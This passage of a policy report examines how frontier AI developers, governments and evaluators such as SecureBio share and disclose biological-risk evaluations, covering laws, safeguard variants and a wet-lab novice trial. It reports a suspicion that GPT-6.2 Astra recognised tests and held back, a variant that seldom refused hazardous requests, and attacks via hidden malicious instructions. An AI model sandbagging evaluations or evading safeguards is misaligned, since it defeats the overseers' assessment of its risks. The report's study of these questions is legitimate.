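Governments are obvious candidates for the role because they can handle secrets and have no product to sell, but they may not tell the public what they find. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results or say who had taken part. A government testing a model on those terms may learn a lot about it, but readers of the model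 report get no statement to rely on.

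## Private sharing between developers, and disclosure to governments

A result that a developer leaves out of its model report may still reach rival developers or a government. If these private channels carried full results and methods, the gaps in public reports would matter less, because somebody outside the company could compare its tests with those of other developers. The largest American developers have had a formal channel between them since March 2025. Governments rely partly on voluntary testing and partly on laws that began taking effect in 2025.

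### The agreement of March 2025

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. The signatories were the six companies listed on its *Membership* page: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary and restricted to members. It covers only major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks.

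The agreement sorts the information into three categories. The last column of the table suggests where biology could fall under each.

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples | A possible biological case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks; inputs designed to make a model misbehave; tampering with training data | A way to make a model answer dangerous questions that it should refuse |
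| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, and signs of a cyberattack | A group trying to steal a model or get around its biological safeguards |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Abilities related to CBRN threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy | A finding that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step |

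Biological evaluation results belong mainly under "capabilities of concern". The Forum's wording covers information about such capabilities but doesn't specify how much. A company could tell the other members only that its new model troubleshoots failed yeast cultures better than most microbiologists, or it could also give them the questions, marking scheme and prompts. Both would count as sharing, but only the second would let another company run the same test on its own model. Because the agreement is voluntary, a member could presumably share nothing in this category and still comply with it.

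The definition of threats may also exclude ordinary misuse, such as someone opening a normal account and asking for help with a pathogen, because it concerns people who break into models or manipulate them. In practice, the Forum seems to take a broader view. Before the agreement, it had already experimented with briefing members on lessons from OpenAI's threat intelligence reports and from several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

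Competition law is one reason for the narrow scope. If six rivals told each other what their unreleased models could do, and several then delayed a release, a regulator might ask whether they had agreed to restrict supply. The Forum spent the year before the agreement working with its members' lawyers to define what they could share and set up legal protections. It says the arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It doesn't explain in its announcements who inside a company may see a rival's information, or what happens if a company uses it to improve a product.

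These concerns probably make some information easier to share than others. Sharing a jailbreak that works on several companies' models reveals little about any company's plans, and every member gains from fixing it. But sharing the full biological results for an unreleased model would show rivals how capable it is and perhaps suggest when it will be released.

### What members report sharing

On 16 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had successfully shared the kinds of information covered by the agreement during its first year. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and enhanced safety protocols, which all concern weaknesses in models or ways of protecting them. The Forum gave no example of a shared finding about a capability, biological or otherwise, so the category that matters most for biological evaluations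 has the least public evidence of use.

It also gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many items members exchanged, how many concerned biology, or whether one company supplied most of them. The Forum said the information had supported members' efforts to improve safety and security, but it did not name a safeguard that had changed as a result. Three months before the update, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found it unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. The update added only the Forum's own statement that members were using it.

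The Forum has an interest in the agreement's success. Its members fund it through fees, and its board has one representative from each of the six companies, most of them from policy or public affairs teams, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). This doesn't make the update false, but no outside body has published a check of it, whereas METR published one for parts of Anthropic's risk reports.

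The most concrete product for biology is a set of resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might make. A vaccine researcher and someone planning harm might both ask how to grow a virus, for example. The Forum used the agreement to develop documents on emerging practice for how models should respond to these prompts, and datasets for evaluating them.

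Such datasets could let companies compare their safeguards directly by running the same prompts. Refusal rates vary widely between models, and a company that sees only its own rates can't easily tell whether it is unusually strict. The comparison would show them much less about what the models can do.

The Frontier Model Forum said it aimed to share more about these resources later in 2026. By September, its *Publications* page listed new briefs on multilingual evaluations for CBRN and cyber risks and on AI agents that use biological tools, but no title about dual-use prompts. Some of the material may never appear in public, because one of the Forum's stated priorities is to share tools that would benefit the wider field but are too sensitive to release openly.

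### Developers outside the agreement

The February update also announced a plan to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, which it did not name. Of the eleven developers in the earlier table of who publishes biological results, seven are not on the Forum's membership list: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi.

These seven include all four companies for which Epoch found no biological results in June 2025. This agreement gives no reason to think that developers that publish no results are sharing them privately. Except for Meta, the companies with the most developed private channel in 2025 also told the public the most.

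The Forum's admission rules help explain the overlap. A member must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. These conditions are reasonable for a group that handles working jailbreaks, since a careless recipient could leak them. But they exclude companies that may have the most to learn. A developer about to release open weights would benefit greatly from hearing that a rival had found a dangerous ability in a model of similar strength, because it could then check its own model for the same ability before giving up control of it.

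Forum membership does not guarantee openness in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on many kinds of disclosure, placed the five members it assessed in the middle of its ranking. IBM, which is not a member, scored 95, and xAI scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new questions and newly assessed companies may explain part of the fall. The index is not specific to biology.

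### The Forum's wet-lab study

The Frontier Model Forum has also funded research that outsiders can read. On 13 June 2025, its *Latest from the FMF* announced a joint wet-lab study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. The study would test whether a leading AI model helps novices complete a multi-step laboratory procedure, compared with a control group that had only the internet. The work would take place at Biosafety Level 2, the second-lowest of the four standard levels of laboratory precaution.

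This is almost certainly the trial that the research nonprofit Active Site began on 26 June 2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the same comparison and acknowledges support from both funders, although the Forum had mentioned only a single model and Active Site gave its participants several. The Forum's list of publications up to September 2026 includes no later wet-lab study.

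The Forum required an independent board of biosafety and national security experts to review the results before publication and decide whether and when to release them. Active Site has since published the results, and it thanks ten advisers, including Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. If these advisers were also the reviewers, the board was less independent than the announcement implied, because Meserole worked for a funder whose members had made the models under test. There is no sign that this affected the findings.

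Review can also be slow. The Forum supported a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund started by AI developers and philanthropists. In June 2025 the Forum said the benchmark was complete and the dataset was awaiting a review for information hazards. That December, its annual report still listed the dataset as forthcoming.

Paying outside researchers produced far more usable evidence than direct exchange between the Forum's members. Active Site disclosed how many people took part in its study, which models they used, and how blinded scientists judged success. The Forum's account of a year of private sharing contains no comparable detail about any test.

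### Voluntary testing by governments

Few governments are equipped to test frontier models themselves. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes that governments mostly lack dedicated systems for reviewing AI like those for medicines and cars. The main exceptions are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both have depended largely on developers' consent.

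In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, describes how the two companies reported on 6 October 2025 further voluntary work with both governments, aimed at evaluating and strengthening the models' safeguards. AISI had said the previous month that developers were giving it deep access to their systems.

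The chemical and biological team at AISI, the British institute, includes virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists as well as machine learning researchers. AISI says in a 2026 job advertisement that the team studies what models can do and how well safeguards work, to inform decisions by governments and AI developers. It does not list outside scientists as part of that audience. A test could therefore serve its purpose if it led a company to fix a filter or a minister to fund a countermeasure, even if nothing about it was made public.

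Governments and companies also draw on some of the same expertise. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions a biology research contract with CAISI, a share in a contract to supply biological evaluations to the EU's AI Office, and licences for several developers to use its tests. Common tests make results easier to compare, but reassuring results from a company and a regulator may not be independent, because a mistake in one answer key could affect both.

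American policy in 2026 focused on cyberattacks. In June, according to a statement from the House Committee on Homeland Security, President Trump ordered a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models. The statement describes no equivalent process for biology. The framework is apparently the one the White House completed in August and kept confidential, so only the government and the company involved might know about a biological test carried out under it.

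### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK announced a separate organisation on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent nonprofit with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from companies, largely in the form of access to their products. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research but promised only to "look to provide" access to its models.

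The lab will initially work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Its broader mission includes understanding biological risks from AI, and its scientists will presumably learn much about what the models can do in biology. But the government has announced no plan for the lab to test models before release or publish evaluation results. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) also reports £120 million of extra funding for AISI, which is more relevant to evaluation. (The article prints the British sums as euros.) AISI already tests frontier models regularly, but more money for testing won't necessarily lead it to publish more.

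### What the disclosure laws require

Voluntary arrangements leave each company free to decide what to share. California's Senate Bill 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI limit that freedom. All three cover biological weapons, but they differ in how much information reaches the public and how much reaches regulators.

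| Rules | When they apply | What developers must publish | What goes to a regulator | What they may keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | A safety framework and, for each new model, summaries of risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
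| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California | Serious incidents, normally within 72 hours | Similar to California |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and model report; serious incidents | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

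#### California

California requires developers to publish results if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

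The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. An uplift study makes a similar comparison, but the law doesn't require a developer to run one or to report how people performed without the model.

A large developer releasing a new model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in its ordinary model report. The law does not define how detailed they must be. Anthropic's description of its 2025 acquisition trial, which left out the range of possible scores, would probably have been enough, as would Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which included no human baselines.

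The law is stricter about the deadline than about the report's content. A developer must publish before or when it deploys the model, so a company could no longer lawfully release its detailed report three months after launch, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For open-weight models, even this deadline is too late for outside scientists to act on the report.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. A worrying score on a biological test does not in itself count as an incident, and the public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law.

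#### New York

The bill that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to what researchers need. It would have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure. Developers would not have had to publish these records, but a usable description would at least have existed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended version largely follows California's model and appears to have dropped the requirement to keep such detailed records.

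The final act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than California's usual 15 days. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules, so New York could ask for more detail later.

Short reporting deadlines could interfere with private sharing. In slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warns governments against designing information-sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting duties. If telling a rival about a newly found jailbreak started a reporting deadline, a company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing. The Forum's warning also suits its members, who would prefer to keep their exchanges from regulators, but the problem is real.

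#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any systemic risks. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter must assess CBRN risks for each model the chapter covers and send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

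This confidential report must include much of what the public reports of 2025 lacked. The developer must describe how it ran each relevant evaluation, what the tasks were, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's performance. It must also compare the scores with human baselines, where these exist, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

Very little of this has to reach the public. The Code calls for a developer to publish a summarised version, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer does not have to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The AI Act also requires the AI Office to protect confidential information.

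The Code covers a different group of companies from the Forum's agreement. xAI and Mistral, which are outside the Forum, signed its safety and security chapter in 2025. Meta, which belongs to the Forum, refused to sign the Code, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the first signatories. A company that refuses to sign is still subject to the AI Act and has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

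#### Whether researchers get the detail they need

None of these rules requires developers to publish enough detail for another scientist to repeat a biological evaluation or combine its results with another study's. California and New York require summaries, which can leave out the scoring scale, the number of participants and the elicitation method without obviously breaking the law. The EU requires developers to give most of that information to a regulator in writing, but not to publish it.

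The laws should still make complete silence rarer. In California, a large developer whose safety framework covers biology must now publish at least a summary of its assessment, and could face a penalty if the summary is false. That is an improvement on what Epoch found in June 2025. However, the size thresholds leave a gap, because a model trained with less computing power, or made by a company with lower revenue, may help a novice just as much.

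Regulators could close some of the remaining gap without publishing anything hazardous. The AI Office will hold descriptions of tests from several competing developers in a broadly similar format, so it is well placed to notice if one of them used a threshold that no model could reach. It could confirm that a company's elicitation was adequate, much as McCaslin and colleagues propose, or publish a comparison of methods without naming the companies. The Code doesn't require it to do either, so a scientist who wants to pool one developer's uplift study with another's still has to ask the developers for the data.

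## An outside evaluator publishes its own report: SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra

An outside evaluator can publish evidence that a regulator would keep confidential, as long as the developer grants access on terms that allow publication. SecureBio published its own report on GPT-6.2 Astra, so readers have an account of the model's biological abilities from SecureBio as well as from OpenAI, which sells the model.

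### From first access to publication

SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated variants that were candidates for release. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its own account on 2 December.

The preliminary findings were probably more useful to OpenAI than the final report, which arrived only four days before release. The preliminary findings arrived 18 days before release, when OpenAI still had time to change the model and have SecureBio test it again.

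SecureBio published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra 15 days after the model's release, although it says it publishes its reports alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Until then, outside readers apparently had to rely on the section about SecureBio's results in OpenAI's model report.

### Why SecureBio tested several variants

GPT-6.2 Astra has two layers of biological safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate software, called a classifier, blocks requests or answers that look hazardous. SecureBio tested variants of the model that shared the same underlying checkpoint (saved version) but had different safeguard layers switched on.

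| Variant | Model refuses by itself | Classifiers | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | On | What an ordinary user could get from the model |
| Classifiers off | Yes | Off | What protection remains if someone gets past the classifiers |
| "Railfree" | No | Off | What the model can do without biological safeguards |

SecureBio switched the classifiers off and found that an early variant seldom refused one class of hazardous requests. OpenAI then corrected this weakness. The production variants refused all these requests, so an evaluator who tested only the finished product would have missed the problem. SecureBio considered the weakness important because attackers may find a way around the classifiers, and developers may switch them off for customers they trust.

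SecureBio checked the correction with the same test that had exposed the problem. The result is good evidence that the new variant refuses those requests, but weaker evidence that it refuses similar requests worded differently.

### Refusal-corrected scores

SecureBio's main scores for knowledge are refusal-corrected, which means that they leave out any question the model refused to answer. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions about yeast. It refuses 20, answers 48 correctly and gets 32 wrong. An evaluator could report any of three scores:

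- 48%, if refusals count as errors (48 ÷ 100)
- 60%, if the evaluator leaves refusals out, as SecureBio does (48 ÷ 80)
- 68%, if refusals count as correct answers (68 ÷ 100)

If the model had answered every question, it would have scored between 48% and 68%, depending on how many of the 20 refused questions it got right. The refusal-corrected score of 60% is the best estimate only if those 20 were about as hard as the rest.

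OpenAI has used the third method for a test of biological risk knowledge developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on this test without credit for refusals and 85.0% with credit. OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability is 80%, so the model passed it only when refusals received credit.

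Counting refusals as correct is a cautious choice when a developer is deciding whether a model needs safeguards, because refusals then can't make the model seem less knowledgeable than it is. But it is a poor way to compare models, since one that refused every question would score 100%.

The same test shows how much refusals can distort a score. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, and Infobae reports that OpenAI gave it no further training. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Without credit for refusals, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, 15 points lower than GPT-Rosalind-6. Most of that gap presumably comes from the difference in refusals, since the underlying model is the same.

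A railfree variant largely avoids the problem, because it answers nearly everything. It also helps when a refusal is ambiguous. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the model sometimes responded that it could not help and then completed part or all of the task anyway. On one set of tasks, SecureBio excluded these attempts from the corrected score even if they had earned marks. That is consistent, but it leaves out help that a real user would have received, so readers also need the uncorrected score and the refusal rate.

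### A mixture of gains and losses

GPT-6.2 Astra gained about three points on the Virology Capabilities Test and improved modestly on SecureBio's test about human pathogens. Its scores fell on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers common laboratory methods, and on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It still scored far above the median human expert on all of these tests. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and did not amount to a distinct step up in biological capability.

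The agentic results were also strong but showed no clear jump. In ReproBAIT, the model reads papers about a specialised biological AI tool and must rebuild the tool independently. The railfree variant scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, where a score above 100% means its version outperformed the published one. On a second agentic test, which involves a hazardous task, it scored three points lower than the railfree variant of GPT-6 Astra.

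Differences this small can depend on the test conditions. The day SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings, OpenAI corrected a SecureBio result in its earlier report on GPT-6 Astra. Infobae explains that the model's World-Class Biology score fell from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original test had allowed web search, while the comparison models were tested without it. This 2.4-point correction is nearly as large as GPT-6.2 Astra's gain in virology.

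The decline on World-Class Biology may also have begun before GPT-6.2. SecureBio measured 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer, well above the corrected figure for GPT-6 Astra, although the two scores may differ in how refusals were handled.

thezvi, who suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the biological tests and held back, sees possible signs of this in its answers to SecureBio too. If so, the model held back selectively, since it improved on both virology tests. It is at least as likely that a new round of training made the model better at some subjects and worse at others. The safeguards themselves don't seem to have hidden much virology knowledge, because the four variants on SecureBio's chart all scored between about 59% and 62%. That comparison can't settle thezvi's question, since every variant might have recognised the test.

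### The rules behind the report

SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent assessments. SecureBio belongs to the Forum, an association of evaluators, and helped write the standard. In its statement of principles, SecureBio explains how it applies AEF-1 and adds some commitments of its own.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's best performance, but SecureBio decided how to test it. SecureBio asks developers for model variants without safety filters or safety training, discloses which variants it received, and says it will tell readers if its access was inadequate.

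SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. Its policy is to disclose in every public report whether it was paid. It does not accept funding that depends on the results, and it gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work.

Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to remove. They may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also withholds hazardous details, sometimes after consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. If it redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

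There is some evidence that these rules work in practice. After OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of organisations, SecureBio reported that the model refused only 66% of high-risk prompts on BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, while the best models refused more than 90%. SecureBio published this result even though it needed OpenAI's cooperation for future assessments, and OpenAI gave it access again in October. SecureBio's account of the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant was also unflattering.

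But readers can't tell from published criticism whether an evaluator has left other criticism out. SecureBio commits to publishing its own report only where it considers disclosure appropriate, which is reasonable for hazardous material but leaves it a lot of discretion. SecureBio also did its own review of the GPT-6.2 assessment against AEF-1. An outside check of that review would be stronger evidence, particularly because SecureBio helped write the standard.

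### How the two accounts differ

OpenAI's model report covers more kinds of evidence than SecureBio's, including OpenAI's internal tests and the work of Sequitur Research and the two pandemic experts. It also gives the company's decision on the capability threshold. SecureBio can't tell readers how OpenAI makes such decisions. thezvi quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it is developing four representative scenarios to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology.

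SecureBio's account is better for comparing models because SecureBio runs the same tests on many companies' models. A new test such as Bio-Probe has no comparable history of results. But OpenAI's testing has moved somewhat closer to SecureBio's. OpenAI's addendum on GPT-Rosalind-6 lists a "multi-select" virology test, so OpenAI appears to have adopted the harder format that it did not use for o3.

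The accounts also differ in how much detail they give about safeguards. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that, in early tests, both GPT-6.2 models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, and that it had adjusted what they refuse. OpenAI's admission was candid but general, while SecureBio described a specific failure in biology, gave the date of the report that led to its correction, and included the result of the second test.

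OpenAI also chose which of the words written by the two pandemic experts the public would read. In the passage that Turner reproduces, OpenAI quotes two sentences from the experts' internal report, whereas SecureBio wrote its own summary.

Neither kind of outside test necessarily checks the developer's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "confirmation", in which an assessor checks the developer's own tests or argument, from "robustness" work, in which an assessor examines the model with different methods. For confirmation, an assessor might repeat the developer's tests, ask whether its laboratory questions represent a bottleneck for an attacker, or check whether the results support the developer's conclusion about safety.

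SecureBio's assessment was mainly robustness work. It gives readers independent scores, but not an independent judgement of whether OpenAI was right to place the model at High rather than Critical. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to confirmation, though they did not cover biology.

### What depends on the developer

SecureBio needs the developer's consent to get early access and railfree variants. A company that expects an unfavorable result can therefore refuse, and readers may never learn that an evaluator asked.

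The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", to complement internal safety processes rather than replace them. The Forum leaves developers to decide the timing and depth of an assessment based on the model, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. It considers outside assessment especially valuable when a model is near or has reached a capability threshold.

Some of this caution is justified. A developer's staff know the system better than any visitor, and a careless assessor could leak a model that has no safeguards. The Forum also notes that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. These are reasons to choose assessors carefully, but they don't explain why the company alone should decide whether an assessment takes place. A regulator could require one and still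 let the company insist on strict security.

Even a cooperative developer may give an outside evaluator little time. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. For GPT-5.5 it had one week, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours of it talking with the test models. They found that rewording a request could weaken some refusals, but SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks and said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get past the safeguards. A short assessment can still find a serious fault, as SecureBio did in the four days before its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is much less reliable for showing that no fault exists.

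A test before release also can't detect later changes. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now runs BioTIER's 542 prompts regularly on models from ten developers. Most results stayed flat between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Biologists probably welcomed that change, but a similar shift in how a model handles hazardous prompts would make its original model report misleading. Repeated testing could reveal such a shift before the next release.

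### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that relies on a developer for fees or future access has a reason not to offend it, even if no payment depends on a particular result. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. They also worry about assessors who own shares in AI companies or later take jobs with them.

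The field is small enough for people to move easily between these roles. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, one author of the written uplift study by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities has worked at OpenAI since June 2026. Nothing suggests this affected the study, and developers need staff who understand biological evaluations. But such moves make it harder to keep companies and their assessors clearly separate.

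Donoughe (2026) reports in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size during 2025. SecureBio has other sources of income, including a three-year European contract that it shares with a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI. Government money makes it easier to turn down a company's terms, but it can't replace access to unreleased models, and the licence fees that developers pay for SecureBio's tests are still a commercial tie.

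An evaluator can also pay for its own public tests. Gray Swan, whose work includes testing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, says it does this and keeps editorial control. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that Gray Swan has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia. Gray Swan still ranked an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions, with attacks succeeding 94.3% of the time. That is encouraging, although a company can offer free public tests only while another part of its business pays for them.

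Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending they cite of $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

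This would stop companies from choosing a lenient assessor or punishing a strict one by ending its contract. Even one contribution at the upper end would be about four times the Forum's existing $12 million AI Safety Fund. But a company could still refuse access or decline to join, so the fund would need rules about both. Rotating evaluators would also be difficult because so few are qualified. SecureBio's comparisons are useful partly because the same organisation has run the same tests for years, and a replacement would have to continue them or start a new series.

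### Deeper audits

Independent funding would not give an evaluator more access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends examining the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, protects their weights and makes safety decisions. Auditors would have secure access to confidential records and staff. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

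At the first level, which the paper treats as current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. The paper recommends that all frontier developers start at this level and that the most advanced ones soon move to the second. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

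The difference matters even for a careful assessment like SecureBio's. An evaluator that accesses a model through the developer's systems normally has to trust the developer's description of it, including whether the tested variant matches the one customers will use. An auditor with access to internal records could check this, and could also find out whether the company had left the results of other biological tests out of its report.

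*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, for example after a major change to the model. To keep auditors honest, it proposes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Those rules would take time and money in a field that already has too few qualified assessors. If governments made such audits compulsory before more assessors were available, assessors would probably rush the checks and certify companies without finding much.

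## The 2025 wet-lab trial and what its shared data later showed

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra measured what the model could do, not whether a beginner could use its help to get results in a laboratory. The largest public experiment on that second question tested much older models. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, funded partly by the Frontier Model Forum, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in how many people in each group completed the main tasks. Almost nine months later, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that bad advice explained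 part of that result.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

The participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied subjects related to biology. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the group with models and 76 to the internet group.

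The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3, with the safety classifiers off. For the internet group, firewalls blocked AI tools, including search engines' AI summaries. Four people in that group admitted to occasionally using AI anyway, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence", a stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and made sure that the products of the tasks could not be combined into anything dangerous.

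For each task, participants received a goal and a fully equipped laboratory. Apart from safety training, they got no instruction, written procedure or human help. They had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and the full analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. After the sessions ended, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, but they were still blind to the groups, so the change could not have deliberately favoured either one. The trial's advisory board, which included a representative from each of two funders, authorised publication.

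### Nine successes out of 153

Four people (5.2%) in the model group completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The table also gives the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Planning assumption (internet, models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | Not part of the calculation |
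| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 53%, 58% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 58.5%, 85.5% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 42%, 63% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | Not part of the calculation |
| Whole core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8%, 40.4% |

The planners' predictions were close for cell culture but far too optimistic for the other two core tasks. They had also expected the models to help most with cloning, the only task on which the model group did worse.

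A null result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but it doesn't show that there was none. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a novice's chances of success by three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher success rate.

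The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast that models would raise completion of the sequence from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 percentage points. A standard calculation from the nine successes puts the true difference between a fall of about 10 points and a rise of about 7. Both the forecast gain and the gain of almost 22 points that the researchers had planned for are well above that range. In METR (2026), someone who helped run the trial reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

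### How many people it would take to detect a doubling

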